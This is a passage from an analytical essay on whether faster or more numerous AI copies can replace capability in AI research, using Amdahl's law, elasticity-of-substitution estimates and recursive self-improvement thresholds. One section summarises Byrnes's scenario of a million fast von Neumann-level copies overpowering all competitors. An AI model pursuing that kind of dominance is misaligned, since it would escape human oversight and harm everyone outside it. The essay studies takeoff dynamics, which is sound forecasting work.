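The numbers are invented, but they show why people disagree about Vinge's question. Someone who imagines a mind in the top row will think speed is worth almost everything, while someone who imagines one in the bottom row will think it is worthless. A dog is surely in the bottom row for most human insights, so Vinge's implied answer was right. The commenter on *Why AI may not foom* made the same point about a chicken's brain running 10,000 times faster and about 10,000 chickens wired together.

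Much of human progress is due to the difference between the first two rows. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that the pace of development depends on which earlier results are available, and gives writing, printing and digital networks as ways to preserve and share them. Better preservation and sharing would also explain Hanson's observation that progress sped up while brains did not.

A language model can write notes and search them later, so it can keep progress that a dog would lose. A bigger problem for a weak general system is checking its work, because repeated attempts help only if there is a reliable way to tell which ones succeeded. Speed should therefore help such a system a lot in programming and formal mathematics, and much less in work such as choosing a business strategy, where even people don't find out for years whether they were right.

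### A million fast von Neumanns

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes makes a far stronger claim for speed and numbers. He imagines a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking at enormous speed and sharing their thoughts directly. They might know nothing about cryptocurrency, but after a day of reading and trying out the code, which to them would be months or years, they would understand it more deeply than any human expert. Byrnes thinks such a group could overpower all its competitors. He also imagines enlarging each mind, but the argument hardly depends on that.

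Copies that start out identical could still develop the variety of skills that makes human groups effective, because one could study chemistry while another studied accounting. This training would delay them, though probably not for long if they learned as fast as Byrnes supposes.

The argument assumes a very high level of ability before it adds speed and copies. Von Neumann was one of the most capable people of his century. Byrnes's minimum for AGI is a system that could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, and he expects that language models will never manage this.

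Byrnes also considers a scenario in which mediocre AGIs spread across the world's chips for five years before the million von Neumanns arrive. He expects the von Neumanns to outbid or crush them. So he does not think large numbers make up for mediocrity, at least against a rival that has both numbers and talent.

Byrnes also discusses a counterargument he associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Developers can copy and speed up a system before it reaches human level, so these advantages should offset its weaknesses early on and make progress gradual. Byrnes replies that something else would then have to hold the system back for years, and he can't see what it would be. Progress in language models has so far fit the counterargument. Companies have run huge numbers of copies of systems that still lacked important abilities, and those abilities improved over several years. Byrnes would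 attribute this to language models being the wrong kind of AI.

### Amdahl's law

Even von Neumann would have to wait for an experiment to finish. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Consider a project that takes 100 days, 80 for thinking and 20 for experiments. If the thinking runs 1,000 times faster, it takes about two hours. The experiments still take 20 days, so the whole project runs 4.98 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would raise this only to five.

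| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times |

The first tenfold speed-up brings most of the benefit unless the work is almost pure thought. *Why AI may not foom* applies the same reasoning to a programmer who spends 5% of the day finding the right place in the code. A tool that eliminated this search would make the programmer only about 5% faster.

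The law treats the amount of each kind of work as fixed, so it underestimates how much a good researcher would speed up. Someone with a thousand times as long to think could choose experiments more carefully, or design smaller ones that give the same answer. If the extra thought halved the time spent on experiments in the example, the project would run almost ten times faster instead of five. A weak general system might not manage this, because choosing the right experiment is one of the harder parts of research.

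### How far thought can replace experiments

Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If it is zero, extra thought is useless without extra experiments, and if it is above one, thought can largely replace experiments. Amdahl's law is the case where the elasticity is one half. The table shows how 1,000 times as much thought would affect research that is 80% thought, with the experiments held fixed.

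| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 5 times |
| 1 | 250 times |
| 2.58 | 700 times |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes an elasticity of one and gives thought a share of 70%, based on labour's share of American research spending. A thousandfold increase in thought would then raise research effort about 126-fold. The elasticity matters far more here than the share, but it isn't based on data.

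Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well compute can substitute for labor in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the labs responded as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. If a lab responds by buying far more compute per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute goes with about 380 times as much compute per employee.

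Because larger models need larger experiments, a second version counted how many experiments near the size of the leading model a lab could run. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the underlying economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same data therefore imply that researchers' thinking could replace most experiments in the first version and none in the second.

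The data are weak for both versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab spent a third as much on it as on training each year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. According to a later estimate for the same company and year, 90% of its research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio could distort both results if the true ratio changed over time, but would not matter if it stayed constant. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second version in particular "could be badly wrong", because their assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant.

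The second version fits Epoch AI's report that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop. If that remains true, a thousand fast researchers sharing one small cluster would soon have to wait to use it.

### What copies lose

Copies are easier to buy than speed, but the work has to be divided among them. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with manufacturing. Doubling the workers, land and machines can always double the output of goods, because the second set can repeat what the first does. In research, a second team that repeats the first team's work adds little of value, because both make the same discovery.

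Models of research often describe this loss with an exponent, λ, so that n researchers make progress n^λ times as fast as one. Another commenter on *Why AI may not foom* guessed that one clever person with 100 days would usually outperform 100 clever people with one day each, and probably 1,000 people too. If 1,000 people only matched the one person, λ would be two-thirds, because 1,000^(2/3) is 100.

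In the earlier example of a model spread over many chips, 100 chips made a single copy 20 times faster. Running 100 separate copies on those chips would be worth 100^(2/3), or about 22 times one copy, which is about as much as the gain from speed. If copies duplicate each other's work more than this, speed is the better use of the hardware. Copies are much better if the job splits up neatly, as searching for bugs in many programs does.

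None of this says how many poor researchers equal a good one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer an exchange rate. They count AI labour as

K × C^γ

where K is the number of copies, C is the exponential of the score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, and γ is somewhere between 0.15 and 0.3. One extra point on the index is then worth 16% to 35% more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so one copy of the newer model would equal between 11 and 120 copies of the older one. The range for γ combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models, so even the wide interval may be too narrow.

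The form of the equation is a bigger concern. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that a model with only one kind of research labour implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible and divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. With unlimited copies of the AI, and with people moving to the remaining tasks, research can speed up by at most

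(1 / (1 − α))^(1 / (1 − σ))

compared with people working alone. Here α is the share of tasks that the AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli's preferred σ is 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times | 59 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 62 times | 13,000 times |

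Buying hardware adds copies but doesn't change α, so a system that can do a tenth of the tasks is nearly useless however many copies run, whichever column is right. For a system that can do 80% of them, the ceiling could be modest or enormous, and σ is too uncertain for us to tell which. Tadepalli's approach fits a weak general system better than the exchange rate does, because such a system completely fails at some parts of a job while doing others well.

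### What faster coding has produced

Programming is a good place to look for these losses, since AI now does a lot of the work. One study found pull requests, or proposed changes to a program, at 2.09 times their baseline (He and colleagues, 2026). Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's account of their study, downloads did not rise to match.

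Amdahl's law gives a rough explanation of the gap. If one stage of making a release became 2.8 times as fast and the whole process became 1.3 times as fast, that stage must have taken about 36% of the original time. The other 64% would be work such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to agree. This is only a plausibility check, because the 180% increase in speed is the top of a range and the two figures may not describe the same projects.

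In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions in two case studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the original questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate. More copies of those agents would have produced a larger amount of competent engineering, but someone would still have had to decide whether any of it answered the question.

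The labs report larger gains for their own staff. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these figures:

- Technical workers in a METR survey in early 2026 reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- Anthropic's staff reported a gain of roughly four times in the document that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
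- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The trend is upward, but none of these figures measures how much faster research goes. The first two are people's opinions of their own productivity, and an influential trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. Lines of code measure activity, and the OpenAI figure measures spending. Anthropic also compared its models with its researchers at choosing what to do next in a project. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models of 2025. This comparison is more informative about research ability because it tests judgement.

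Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research Claude has taken over. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and had Claude models rate how far each was automated. It reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If that 26% were Tadepalli's α, unlimited copies could speed up research at most 2.2-fold at his preferred σ, less than the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff had reported months before. The two numbers measure different things, but the comparison is a reason to doubt the fourfold figure.

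### How quantity could become quality

Copies that cannot do a strong system's work might still build a strong system if they find better algorithms and each improved system can search for the next improvement. This is the most generous reading of "compute alone". Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on a similar idea, his proposal that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gave enough support for growth assumptions of this kind.

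*Why AI may not foom* considers an AI that arrives in 2080, after 80 years of research, and is exactly as good at AI research as all the world's researchers together. It makes a year of progress each year, so doubling the quality of its software takes about 58 years. The essay also assumes that twice the hardware makes the search for improvements twice as fast, so with a thousand times the hardware, the same doubling would take about three weeks. The points in this section about experiments and duplicated work are reasons to expect a doubling time between those two figures.

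For the loop to keep accelerating on its own, each round of improvement has to boost research enough to achieve the next, harder round. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the threshold from past data, in which a tripling of research effort has gone with a tripling of algorithmic efficiency. That efficiency gain adds about seven points to Epoch's index. Those seven points must then triple research effort again, so each point must raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

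They compare this with what Anthropic's staff reported. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If the fourfold productivity gain is right, and AI was no help at the start, each point raised productivity by 9%. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, so the true figure per point is probably further below the 15% threshold, although they also think it is rising. The calculation is very rough because it takes the gain from a survey about one model and the score from another, and because engineering is only part of research.

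Tadepalli's result is less settled and depends on two conditions instead of one. AI has to take over new research tasks fast enough, and it has to become cheaper to run fast enough that the copies are not spread too thinly. Each condition is met when its value is above 1, and he estimates 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover published estimates that disagree widely. The rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all his other inputs together.

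His model assumes that experiments and training runs never hold research back. Whitfill and Wu show that if they do, and thought cannot replace them, the loop accelerates without limit only if better algorithms make further ideas so much easier to find that human researchers could have started an explosion without AI. They consider this condition fairly implausible.

The loop may also run for a while and then stall. AI is best at improving things that a program can check quickly, such as the code that runs arithmetic on a chip. If that code already runs at half of the chip's theoretical speed, improving it can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues note that when the total cost of training is the sum of a part that is easy to reduce and a part that is hard to reduce, progress on the easy part speeds up overall improvement only for a while. This is Amdahl's law applied to the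 algorithm instead of the project.

Better algorithms may need more computing power too. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which ability equals training compute multiplied by whichever is smaller, algorithm quality or training compute. If a lab's AI copies discovered a far better algorithm overnight, the lab would benefit only up to the point where algorithm quality equalled training compute, and it would have to buy more chips to gain anything further. They add that past gains may have depended on scale only because researchers with growing budgets looked for methods that suited large machines. Human or AI researchers with little hardware might look for different methods.
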